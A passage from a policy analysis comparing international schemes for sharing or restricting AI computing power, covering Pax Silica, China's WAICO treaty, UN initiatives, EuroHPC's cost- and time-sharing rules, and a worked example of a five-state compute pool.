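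The loss of the word "processors" matters more for a state that wants chips of its own. Access to processors most naturally means being able to buy them, but a supplier can expand access to compute by renting out hours in a data centre that it owns and can switch off. India and the United States had also mentioned "development", which could have covered help with designing or making hardware, and nothing in the June text replaces it.

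Many of the other changes made the text easier for more governments to sign. India and the United States had presented themselves as the world's largest and oldest democracies, language that would have been awkward for Qatar or the UAE. They also called for an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly" to innovation and warned against a "paralysis of fear". The June signatories kept the support for innovation but dropped the polemical language. The softer wording on regulation presumably helped European governments, which have the AI Act to defend.

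Removing the name Pax Silica opened the statement to governments outside the group. Bahrain signed it although it had not been admitted to Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The same report says Pax Silica has 35 members, which confuses the statement's signatories with the Declaration's.

Some analysts attach great significance to the February text. *India and the United States*, from the Singapore research institute ISAS, describes the partnership as a reboot of "the compute layer". Four months later, Indian officials were still worried about losing AI access, and they raised the danger of sudden export restrictions in talks with the Americans during the June summit. S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry, came away believing he had an assurance that access "once it is provided, will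 not be cut off", according to Patel (2026), in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*.

Bhandari had asked for this kind of assurance in March. It would be the most valuable clause in an access treaty, because a buyer that builds its public services on foreign chips and models is easy to pressure afterwards. But the assurance was given orally, Krishnan is the only named source for it, and the joint statement issued at the same summit contains nothing like it.

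### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The declaration deals mainly with protecting technology. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes its contents, based on the State Department's press release.

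The signatories are the ten states that had joined Pax Silica by the end of February: the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India. The caption of the State Department photograph in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the same ten. None of the 17 later members signed. The United Kingdom is the only European signatory. Other European states were expected to follow, but no report up to early December names one that has. The Philippines did not sign either. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reported that tens of thousands of people there were protesting against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub.

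The signatories agreed on two categories of assets to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, know-how and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile state a military advantage or economic leverage if it stole or bought them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. AI chips and data centres seem to fit these descriptions, but the press release does not set a technical threshold like the one in the US rule on remote access.

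The declaration also proposes five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in major sectors of the economy;
- cooperation on AI supply chains;
- "safe harbours" and secure hubs for supply chains;
- the security and resilience of AI.

None of the five groups is specifically about sharing compute, though the supply-chain group could take it up. The State Department says the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". That is partly fair, since the first Declaration had no standing bodies and no shared definition of what needed protecting. But the groups are only proposals, and the governments have agreed to strengthen enforcement of their own national policies but have no common export rule. The measures mainly restrict what outsiders can obtain, and, as in the original Declaration, the members do not limit their own use of compute.

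### Money announced and money spent

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund. The money would support critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, and the department hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds.

Before an American agency can pay anyone, Congress has to appropriate the money and the agency has to commit it through a grant or contract. The State Department said it would work with Congress on allocating the announced $250 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records that any of it had been appropriated, committed or paid out.

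Outside contributions are also hard to establish. The Atlantic Council says at least three members have committed funding through their sovereign wealth funds. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, refers more cautiously to "proposed investment" through Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala.

The other main project is a cargo-verification system that would start in Panama. It would use cryptography to check shipments and AI to assess their risk, and low-risk cargo would get through customs faster. The State Department invited applications on 12 August and closed them eight days later. It described a commitment of up to $50 million for both the pilot and a possible expansion to other countries, but the public listing put estimated total funding at zero. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed award or start of work by 17 November, though it notes that its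 search could have missed one. Bean gives the request as $50 billion instead of $50 million, which must be a slip.

| Project | Announced | Confirmed as awarded or spent |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | None found |
| Panama cargo verification | Up to $50 million | None found by 17 November 2026 |

Neither project is designed to buy members computing power, but Bean suggests that the Panama system's real-time tracking of shipments would help governments enforce export controls on AI chips. The system's second phase would extend to India, parts of Latin America and some countries outside Pax Silica, such as Indonesia. If the system worked, it would give several states a shared source of evidence about where chips go, which both access and restraint agreements need.

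The UAE has proposed a similar system for chips after delivery. Middle East AI News reports that the UAE offered the group a platform based on G42's monitoring system. No public text makes either system a condition of membership.

### A step towards a treaty?

The best argument for Pax Silica as a first step is its speed. It went from seven signatories to 27 in under eight months, and a two-state text became a 35-government statement in about four months. Governments could sign quickly because they took on no legal duties and did not have to agree on export controls, China or regulation first. Officials from these governments now meet regularly, and the working groups could give them specific problems to solve.

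Bean makes a related case for the hub-and-spoke design, arguing that it lets the United States combine the common declaration with separate agreements suited to each partner's strengths, so Australia can contribute minerals and Singapore its port and communications links. The Atlantic Council adds that a single framework for the whole supply chain avoids the problem of earlier US schemes, which favoured a country on one technology but ranked it lower on another. India, Singapore and the UAE had all objected to their second-tier status under the AI Diffusion Rule.

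The same flexibility leaves the United States with nearly all the control over compute. Members have promised the group very little, and their important commitments are in bilateral deals with Washington. The Atlantic Council found that members would receive "concierge" help in buying American AI products, while foreign companies appeared ineligible for the US programme that packages those products for export.

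Bean also reports the usual criticisms that the group is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership. Canada and Mexico are missing, although both are neighbours and major trading partners of the United States. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argued that the group needed a mechanism for bringing in new members. The group has since added many members but still has no published criteria, so a state that wants to join cannot know what would qualify it.

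Results are the weakest part of Pax Silica's record. Bean found "few tangible outcomes" after the June summit, though he counts a training initiative with Stanford University and the Panama pilot as notable. He wanted investment announcements, contracts to buy minerals, construction or a line in the US budget by the first anniversary on 12 December 2026. So far a Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy, but that does not commit any funding. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* had warned that a group covering so many parts of the supply chain would have many veto points and could become a forum that "discusses everything and delivers little".

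China objects to the whole approach. The state-run Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. The charge of exclusivity has some basis, since there is no open route to membership and the November text is largely about keeping technology from hostile states. The blockade charge is harder to sustain against Pax Silica itself, because the legal restrictions on China's chip supply come from national export controls, most of them older than the group, and a few members also belong to the China-led organisation in Shanghai.

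Whether Pax Silica leads towards a treaty depends on the kind of treaty. If anything, it seems to make a treaty to limit training less likely. When India signed in February, the US delegation argued at the same summit for the "rejection of global governance" of AI, in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The June signatories then backed lighter regulation, and Helberg said the future of AI would belong to whoever "builds the most capacity".

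In the June statement, 35 governments at least endorse the aim of expanding access to compute. An access treaty would also require them to agree on amounts, and the United States to give up the discretion it used on Singapore in November. The additional signatures and later texts have not brought that closer.

Cooperation has advanced furthest on protecting technology. Ten states have described what they want to protect and proposed a group to work on it, and the United States has an interest in getting its partners to adopt controls like its own. If these texts ever lead to a binding agreement, it is more likely to keep chips and know-how from outsiders than to guarantee members a share of computing power.

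## Organizations open to every state: the Shanghai body and the United Nations

Pax Silica is open only to states that the United States wants as members. China and the United Nations have set up bodies that any state can join, but these have almost no computing power to give out. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, has a founding treaty, while the UN has a declaration, a new forum for debate and plans for a fund. None of these obliges a state to supply compute or limit its use.

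### From a speech to 38 signatures

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital and AI divide. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a project that represents European standards bodies in China, traces the idea to a 2023 Chinese initiative. That initiative stressed each state's sovereignty over AI and called for developing the technology as a global public good under the UN.

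*China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which China released on the day of Li's speech, also calls AI an "international public good". The phrase fits open models better than compute, because any number of countries can copy a published model, but a chip in use by one country is not available to another.

Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended, although WAICO is independent of the UN. Eight more states signed two weeks later, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them all. SESEC's full list of the 37, which counts Russia as Asian, looks like this:

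| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
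| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

Singapore is not on the list, although some accounts count it as a member. In November the Foreign Ministry referred to 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*) but did not name the newcomer, so Singapore's membership is unconfirmed. Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the July conference, is not on the list either, and neither are India, Nigeria or any member of the European Union. Kazakhstan has also signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

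SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half the world's territory and population. This is generous, since their populations add up to about 3.3 billion people, or two fifths of the world total. China accounts for more than 40% of those people.

### What the founding agreement provides

Unlike the Pax Silica Declaration, WAICO's agreement is a treaty, so a state that ratifies it takes on legal duties, though light ones. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the main articles in a 2026 account.

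The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the Foreign Ministry said China was the first to do so, which left two more ratifications needed at that point.

A participation threshold of three is very low, which suits an agreement that requires little of its members, since an early member loses little if other states stay out. A restraint treaty with the same threshold would bind three states while their competitors kept training larger models. Magliveras sees a risk even for WAICO, because if it started with three members and failed to grow, it would be hardly more than a bilateral arrangement.

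**Accession and withdrawal.** Membership is open to all states, and the agreement lists no criteria. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, must still approve each applicant. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it must pay the contributions it already owes.

**Council and voting.** The Council holds a plenary session every year and elects a chairperson, taking fair geographical balance into account. A quorum is two thirds of the members. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort fails, a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a proposal. If all 38 voted, 13 could block one. Magliveras mentions no veto for China or any other member.

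A Secretariat in Shanghai carries out the Council's decisions. SESEC reported in the summer that WAICO was still settling its leadership. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

**Funding.** WAICO members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The postal scale has ten contribution classes and one more for the least developed countries. WAICO can also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Other governments, companies and individuals may contribute if the Council agrees and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects.

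### No duty to share compute

Magliveras's account of the agreement contains no duty to share chips, data-centre capacity or computing time. The closest provisions are one of WAICO's purposes, to bridge the AI divide by making AI technologies and services more accessible, and one of its functions, to build a platform that matches supply with demand among members.

Such a platform could be useful. Kenya, for instance, might register a need for GPU hours, and a Chinese cloud company with spare capacity might offer to sell them. But no member has to make an offer, and matching would not relieve a shortage that affects everyone on the platform.

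The agreement contains no commitment to restraint either. Members are to address AI risks collectively and coordinate their governance rules and technical standards, but Magliveras describes no limit on training runs and no duty to report them. WAICO covers only civilian AI, so any compute rules made there would leave out military data centres, even though the same chips can serve civilian and military purposes.

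Magliveras thinks WAICO might even issue binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. That seems doubtful for a commitment as demanding as sharing compute. Magliveras cites no article that would make such guidelines binding on a member that voted against them, and a state asked to give up chips could leave after a year.

A voluntary scheme would be easier to set up. The Council could create a working group on compute, accept donated computing time from governments or companies, and distribute it by need. It could also adapt the contribution scale so that states in higher classes gave more hours. The agreement's provisions on subsidiary bodies and outside funding seem broad enough to allow this, but no member has announced such a plan.

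### What China has offered separately

At the July conference President Xi Jinping made several offers to developing countries, which Caixin Global lists:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years;
- centres for cooperation on uses of AI, set up with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN);
- Mazu, a Chinese AI system for early weather warnings, in 30 countries.

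The list includes no chips or computing time. The training offer is also modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of the other 37 members if they shared the places equally and no one else took part. The weather system could bring immediate benefits, but receiving a finished service doesn't necessarily give a country computing power it can use for anything else.

Some of the guests had asked for more. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, wanted AI governance to cover the whole supply chain, starting with semiconductors, and offered to host a regional office of WAICO.

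China has more to offer in software. At the conference, Guterres praised its open-source models as valuable for the world. An open model saves a poorer country the high cost of training one from scratch, and a university can run a small one on a few chips. Serving an advanced model to millions of people still takes a large data centre, which is why Guterres also asked for affordable computing.

### The United Nations track

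The UN's main text on compute is the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Its language on compute is brief. Governments commit to forming partnerships that increase access to open models, training data and compute, and to helping developing countries build capacity in high-performance computing. The Compact is a political declaration and does not specify how much compute to provide or who should supply it.

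The Compact also asked the Secretary-General to find ways to pay for this through voluntary contributions. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to provide skills, data and affordable computing power. In July, nearly two years after the Compact, he said that the UN would soon propose a specific fund, according to Caixin Global. A UN network for building AI skills was further along, with more than 20 countries taking part, including China.

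Three billion dollars is twelve times what the State Department has announced for its Pax Silica Fund, but it would buy only a small share of the world's compute. If the UN spent all of it on chips, at an assumed $20,000 per H100-equivalent, it would get 150,000, less than 1% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted, and would have nothing left for buildings, electricity or training. That many chips could still matter a great deal to universities and health services in countries that now have almost none, so the fund makes more sense as a way to provide a basic supply than to compete with the leading companies.

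Two other UN bodies deal with AI as a whole. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, published in Russian as *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which reviews evidence and doesn't tell governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested parties that first met in Geneva in July 2026.

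Under the resolution, the Dialogue's co-chairs summarise the discussion, and governments can later draw on the summaries when they review the Compact. The Dialogue was not set up to negotiate a treaty, so the Geneva session could put compute on the agenda but not allocate it. Magliveras concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that governments at the UN are not discussing a treaty on AI.

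The UN General Assembly can open treaty negotiations whenever enough members vote for them. It did so on cybercrime in 2019 despite American opposition, and adopted the resulting convention five years later. It could legally do the same for compute, but the states that own the chips could decline to ratify the treaty.

### The India AI Impact Summit

The New Delhi summit where India signed the Pax Silica Declaration also produced a separate declaration with much broader support. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China. It takes note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources, including compute.

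The charter is voluntary and non-binding, and "takes note of" is among the weakest diplomatic phrases, since a government can take note of something it does not plan to carry out. The text is still useful evidence of where agreement is possible. Washington and Beijing could both accept the general aim of wider access as long as it required nothing of them, and the summit did not ask for any limit on training.

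### The Shanghai and UN tracks compared

| | WAICO | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any state, with the Council's approval | All 193 UN members already belong |
| What binds | A treaty, once three states have ratified it; no duty on compute | Nothing on compute; the Compact is a political declaration |
| Who pays | Members on a sliding scale, plus approved gifts and project income | Voluntary contributors, once there is a fund |
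| Who holds chips | Mainly China, with about 10% of the compute supplied since 2022 | The members; the UN has no significant stock to share |
| Position of the United States | Not a member | A member, but opposed to global governance of AI |

WAICO has a firmer legal basis but fewer members than the UN. One of its functions is to help its work converge with the UN's, so the two could eventually reinforce each other. Magliveras expects that any rules WAICO agreed would carry weight in the Global Dialogue, and cites a suggestion that China will use the organisation to influence UN debates. Thirty-eight states, about a fifth of the UN's membership, could arrive in Geneva with a common position on compute.

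### Reasons to start wide

Bilateral bargaining favours states that have something to trade. The UAE could offer investment and cheap energy, and Australia has minerals. Most states have no data centres fit for advanced AI, and many also have little capital, but Lesotho's vote counts as much as China's in the WAICO Council or the General Assembly. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that developing countries have far too small a role in AI governance and that existing efforts are fragmented. The newspaper is promoting its own government's project, but the complaint is reasonable, and the UN Secretary-General has made a similar one.

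Early members of WAICO can also help write its rules, because its Council has yet to settle the financial regulations and rules of procedure. A group of African members that wanted a compute programme could propose one before other priorities used up the budget. By contrast, the 20 parties that joined Pax Silica after its launch signed a declaration that seven governments had already agreed.

Broad membership matters even more for restraint, because if only a few states limited large training runs, developers could move to a country outside the agreement. A body with members on several continents would leave developers fewer places to go, and it would already have a secretariat and voting rules if governments later decided to negotiate limits. For now this advantage is mostly theoretical, because WAICO does not include the country with most of the world's compute and its members have not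 asked for limits on training.

Starting with an organization open to every state need not be slow, either. WAICO went from a speech to a treaty with 29 signatures in less than a year, while Pax Silica took almost eight months to collect 27 signatures on a text with no legal force. Ratification is slower. WAICO had one ratification after nearly four months, and China, as host and initiator, had more reason than any other state to ratify quickly.

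### Reasons for doubt

The most serious problem is supply. If China gave WAICO 1% of its computing power, that would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate of China's share and Stanford HAI's world total. Each of the other 37 members would get roughly 460. G42 alone received a licence for up to 35,000 GB300s, each much faster than an H100. China has little compute to spare because Huawei's output is small and Chinese companies are already short of chips and renting compute abroad.

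American chips could not easily fill the gap. WAICO's members include several countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Under the American remote-access rule of November 2026, a shared data centre using American chips would soon need Washington's permission if it served companies from every member on equal terms. The same rule also requires licences for imports by three founding members, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, though the stated reason was the risk of diversion, not membership of WAICO.

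Critics also worry about Chinese influence. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026) describes WAICO as a tool for uniting developing countries around China's vision of AI governance. The agency is not a neutral source, since Ukraine is at war with Russia, a founding member of WAICO. But SESEC, which has less at stake, compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether the organisation will be pluralist or spread Chinese standards in practice. Magliveras calls WAICO a project devised and so far executed by one state.

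The other members can formally outvote China, so its influence is more likely to come from hosting the Secretariat and from being the only member with a large AI industry to offer models, courses and equipment. Technical standards could matter most for compute. If members build their public services on software written for Huawei's chips, switching to another supplier later will be expensive, much as it is for countries that depend on Nvidia. Members with money and alternatives can limit this dependence by buying from both sides, but the poorest members are least able to.

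Magliveras expects Western states to stay out, partly because the European Union and others already have AI rules of their own. That reason is not very convincing, since a state can have an AI law and still join a body that coordinates training and standards. Distrust of China is probably a bigger obstacle, as is the lack of any obvious benefit for countries that already have access to American chips.

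The difficulty at the UN is American opposition. When the General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote showed broad support for a UN role, but US opposition matters because the country would be an obvious contributor to any fund.

The UN could avoid part of this problem by using the fund to rent computing time from American cloud companies for researchers in poorer countries. The fund would need no contribution from the US government if other governments, companies and foundations paid for it. But the United States could still restrict the chips or services going to particular countries, and no agreement would entitle the UN to object.

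## Computing power owned in common by several states

WAICO and the UN have few chips to distribute, and Pax Silica's members get theirs under rules that Washington can change. States can instead pool computing power by building computers together and dividing the computing time under rules they agree on beforehand. Once the pool has its chips, each member is entitled to its share and doesn't have to ask a foreign supplier each time. A pool can limit what members do with the shared machines, but not what they do with their own.

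### How EuroHPC shares costs and computing time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with money from the EU budget and from its participating states. It has bought 12 so far, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, as EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports.

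Under the founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU budget covers up to half the cost of buying and running a top-class machine, and up to 35% for a mid-range one. The host state pays the rest, or several states form a hosting consortium and split it. Across all projects, the states must at least match the EU's contribution. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the ceiling on that contribution from €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion.

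Each funder receives computing time in proportion to its contribution. If the EU budget pays for half of a machine, the EU gets half of the hours and the host keeps the other half. Members of a hosting consortium decide among themselves how to split their share.

The EU awards its own hours to the projects that reviewers judge best, rather than dividing the hours by country. Researchers, public bodies and smaller companies can apply. Public-sector users pay nothing, while commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the EU's hours. A Bulgarian university can therefore win time on a German machine to which Bulgaria contributed only through the EU budget. But selection by merit probably favours countries that already have strong research, and the regulation guarantees no country a minimum.

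The EU always has half of the votes on EuroHPC's Governing Board. The rules for the other half depend on the decision:

| Decision | Who shares the other half of the votes | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| General matters | All participating states, equally | The EU and half of the states' votes |
| Most decisions on buying and running machines | EU member states only | The EU and 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
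| Certain decisions on one particular machine | The states that pay for it, by contribution | 75% of all votes |

The EU can block any decision but cannot pass one alone.

### How non-EU states take part

EuroHPC had 35 participating countries when Britain joined in May 2024, according to the UK government. Albania became the 36th in June 2025 (Western Balkans Info Hub, *Albania Joins the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*). A non-EU state can apply if it is associated with one of two EU funding programmes, Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. It must contribute money or resources, and the Governing Board considers what the state would add. Any member can leave with six months' notice.

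Non-EU members have fewer rights. They can join a hosting consortium and negotiate a share of the machine's computing time, but the machine must be in an EU country. They also have no vote on most decisions about buying and running machines.

### Europe's planned gigafactories

EuroHPC's existing machines are too small to train the largest AI models. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that governments would provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, but that only about €1 billion was committed. The Commission wants the sites working by mid-2028, according to *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews, 2026).

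The EU budget will pay up to 17% of the capital cost of each site's computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match that. A consortium that can include private companies pays the rest and the running costs. Computing time is again divided in proportion to contributions. If governments pay 34%, they get about a third of the hours, or the equivalent of 34,000 chips at a site with 100,000. The consortium controls the other two thirds, so states share only part of a gigafactory's computing power.

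Governments keep a veto over some of the consortium's decisions. A public body at each site must approve any change of ultimate ownership, any transfer of critical assets out of the EU, and any access deal with a non-EU organisation that raises security concerns.

EuroHPC places few restrictions on its users. Under the original regulation, they were to "focus on civilian applications", but the January 2026 amendment removed those words.

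### An invented pool of five states

Suppose states A to E supply 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5% of a pool of 100,000 chips. The simplest rule would give each state the share it supplied. A more equal rule would divide half of the computing time in proportion to contributions and the other half equally. Each state would then receive half of its contributed share plus 10% of the total, because the equal half is split five ways. State A would get 20% + 10% = 30%.

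| State | Contribution (%) | Share if a tenth of the time is divided equally (%) | Share if half is divided equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 24.5 | 22.5 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| E | 5 | 6.5 | 12.5 |

Under the half-and-half rule, A gives up a tenth of the pool, or 10,000 chips, and pays a third more per hour than under the simple rule. E gets two and a half times what it paid for.

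A could still be better off in the pool. If its own 40,000 chips would have stood idle a quarter of the time, it loses nothing by taking 30% of a pool that is always busy. It also breaks even if buying together gets the members a third more computing power for the same money. A could also take its share as a block of time on all 100,000 chips, which would cut a job that takes seven and a half months on its own chips to three months.

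But A could do better than building alone by forming a pool with B and C and leaving out D and E, the two smallest states. Under the same rule, A would get the equivalent of 34.2% of the original pool, B 26.7% and C 24.2%, a gain of about 4 percentage points each. If the members divided only a tenth of the computing time equally, the gain would be less than 1 point. D and E could also make themselves harder to leave out by offering something other than money, such as cheap electricity or a good site.

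A would give up some control as well. If the EU were also a partner and EuroHPC's rule for individual machines applied, A would have 20% of all the votes. Blocking a decision takes more than 25%, so A would need the support of B, C, or both D and E.

EuroHPC largely avoids this quarrel because the computing hours it shares widely are those the EU budget paid for, while the host keeps all the hours it funded. A pool outside the EU would have no common budget, so any extra hours for small members would have to come from larger members.

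### Plans for a wider pool

The most detailed plan is the Paris Peace Forum blueprint of November 2025, written by 29 researchers with Charles Martinet of Oxford as lead drafter. It proposes that "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together. Bridge powers are countries with significant talent, data and computing power, but not enough to keep up with the leading developers alone. The blueprint does not list the member countries.

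The plan relies mainly on Europe for capacity. It counts JUPITER's 24,000 GPUs, the French supercomputer Alice Recoque and five gigafactories, which were expected by 2027. Alice Recoque and the gigafactories have both been delayed. EuroHPC now expects Alice Recoque in 2027, and the gigafactories are due in 2028. According to the blueprint's own data, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, about 7% of the American figure.

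The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading chip cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These are the costs of one run and one cluster, not yearly budgets, and the figure for the run excludes researchers' pay.

Most of the work would happen at a few central sites. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff and receive access and licensing rights in proportion, as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Appointed managers would make daily decisions under the members' oversight. Other countries could take part more loosely as research partners.

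The plan assumes that members can keep buying American chips, that data centres in different countries can train a model together, and that clever methods can make up for some of the missing scale. It also assumes that leading researchers would join, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes people born in those countries who have built their careers in American companies.

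The OECD.AI post, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, is a short version of the blueprint with the same members, costs and assumptions, and does not represent the OECD's official view. It compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries would share the cost of training, and each would run the model for itself. The post also describes a project in which GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol are working on ways to train models jointly while each centre keeps its data at home. Such methods would remove one political objection to pooling, but the project does not show that several countries can train a leading model at competitive speed.

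In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose that a small coalition of middle powers and public-interest organisations own and govern AI infrastructure together. The coalition would deliver pilot projects over 36 months on green energy trade, putting a value on nature, and monitoring biological threats. The abstract gives no list of members, number of chips or budget.

Their article in the Taipei Times (2025) describes how computing centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia share the work of running Apertus, an open Swiss language model. For training, it proposes an "Airbus for AI", a laboratory in which governments and companies would build basic models and release them to everyone. National laboratories could then move up to 70% of their spending on basic training to specialised models and practical uses.

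Taylor and Tan assume that cooperation on useful projects can start without long treaty negotiations. The example of Apertus supports this assumption for running a finished model, since each centre can answer queries separately and leave at any time. A joint laboratory costing billions would need firmer promises, because a member that withdrew halfway through a training run could leave the others without enough chips.

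### Dependence on American chips

The blueprint acknowledges that sufficient computing power means, in practice, "U.S.-produced GPUs", and that ending this dependence would require separate investment in semiconductors. The gigafactories will also use American chips.

A pool, like any owner of chips, is safe from a sudden cut-off only for a while. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, a pool that stopped buying chips would have less than a third of its original share after one year and less than a tenth after two.

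A pool could bargain better than its members could separately. EuroHPC can already negotiate framework contracts for AI processors that all the gigafactories may use. Members might also have something the United States needs, such as ASML's chipmaking machines, which the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge suggests could be used to cut countries off from advanced chips. Carrying out that threat would also hurt the pool, since its own chips come from factories that use ASML's machines.

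Some analysts would use this bargaining power differently. Chatham House argues that for many middle powers, siding with either the United States or China makes more strategic sense than spreading limited resources over several partnerships. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers make binding promises to buy from each other's AI companies, either within Pax Silica or alongside it. Such promises would need less money up front than a shared laboratory but would not by themselves provide computing power.

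### The rising cost of training

By a rough calculation, a planned European gigafactory with 100,000 chips could repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra in under four months. This assumes that each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and runs at 40% of its rated speed. By mid-2028, however, the leading training run could be about 4.6 times as large as Astra's, if it grows at the blueprint's rate of 2.4 times a year. That estimate is probably too low, because the rate is for growth in cost, and the same money buys more computing power each year.

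| Computing power used | Time for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | Time for a leading run in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One whole gigafactory | 3.6 months | 17 months |
| Governments' third of one gigafactory | 11 months | 4 years |
| Governments' third of all seven | 1.5 months | 7 months |

No country could train a leading model in 2028 with the government share of a single site, but the government shares of all seven sites combined might be enough. The governments would have to give all their hours to one model for seven months, and the sites would have to work together with almost no loss of speed. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments and failed attempts, which the table leaves out.

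The blueprint's projections may also be too low. It projects a cost of $1.15 billion for a single training run in 2026, but its notes cite the head of Anthropic, who expected $5–10 billion by that year. A pool might therefore reach the frontier once and be unable to afford the next model. It would be easier to sustain a good model some months behind the best.

### Control in a crisis

The blueprint recommends that members minimize their use of computing power that is foreign-owned or located in non-member countries, because the provider could tamper with the work or cut off access. But a member that hosts the machines has the same physical control over them. In a war or an energy shortage, its government could take them over or turn off the power.

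At the EU's request, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access for emergency services, crisis management or projects that the EU considers essential for security and defence. This rule is in an article about the EU's share of the computing hours, so it probably does not affect the host's share. But a Norwegian researcher using the EU's hours could lose a place to a defence project that Norway had no say in.

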